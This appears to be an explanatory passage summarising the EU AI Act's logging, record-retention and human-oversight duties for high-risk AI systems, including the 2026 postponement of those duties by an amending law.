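Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" covers the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring, and AI in products subject to the safety laws listed in Annex I. A code-review tool would normally fall outside both groups.

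The EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, list the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. The rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result, as datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains.

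aai-institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. A hiring system's log could therefore contain every output without showing whether any was right.

Gan and Gan summarise Article 14 of the Act as requiring systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

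None of these duties for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Providers will still need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.
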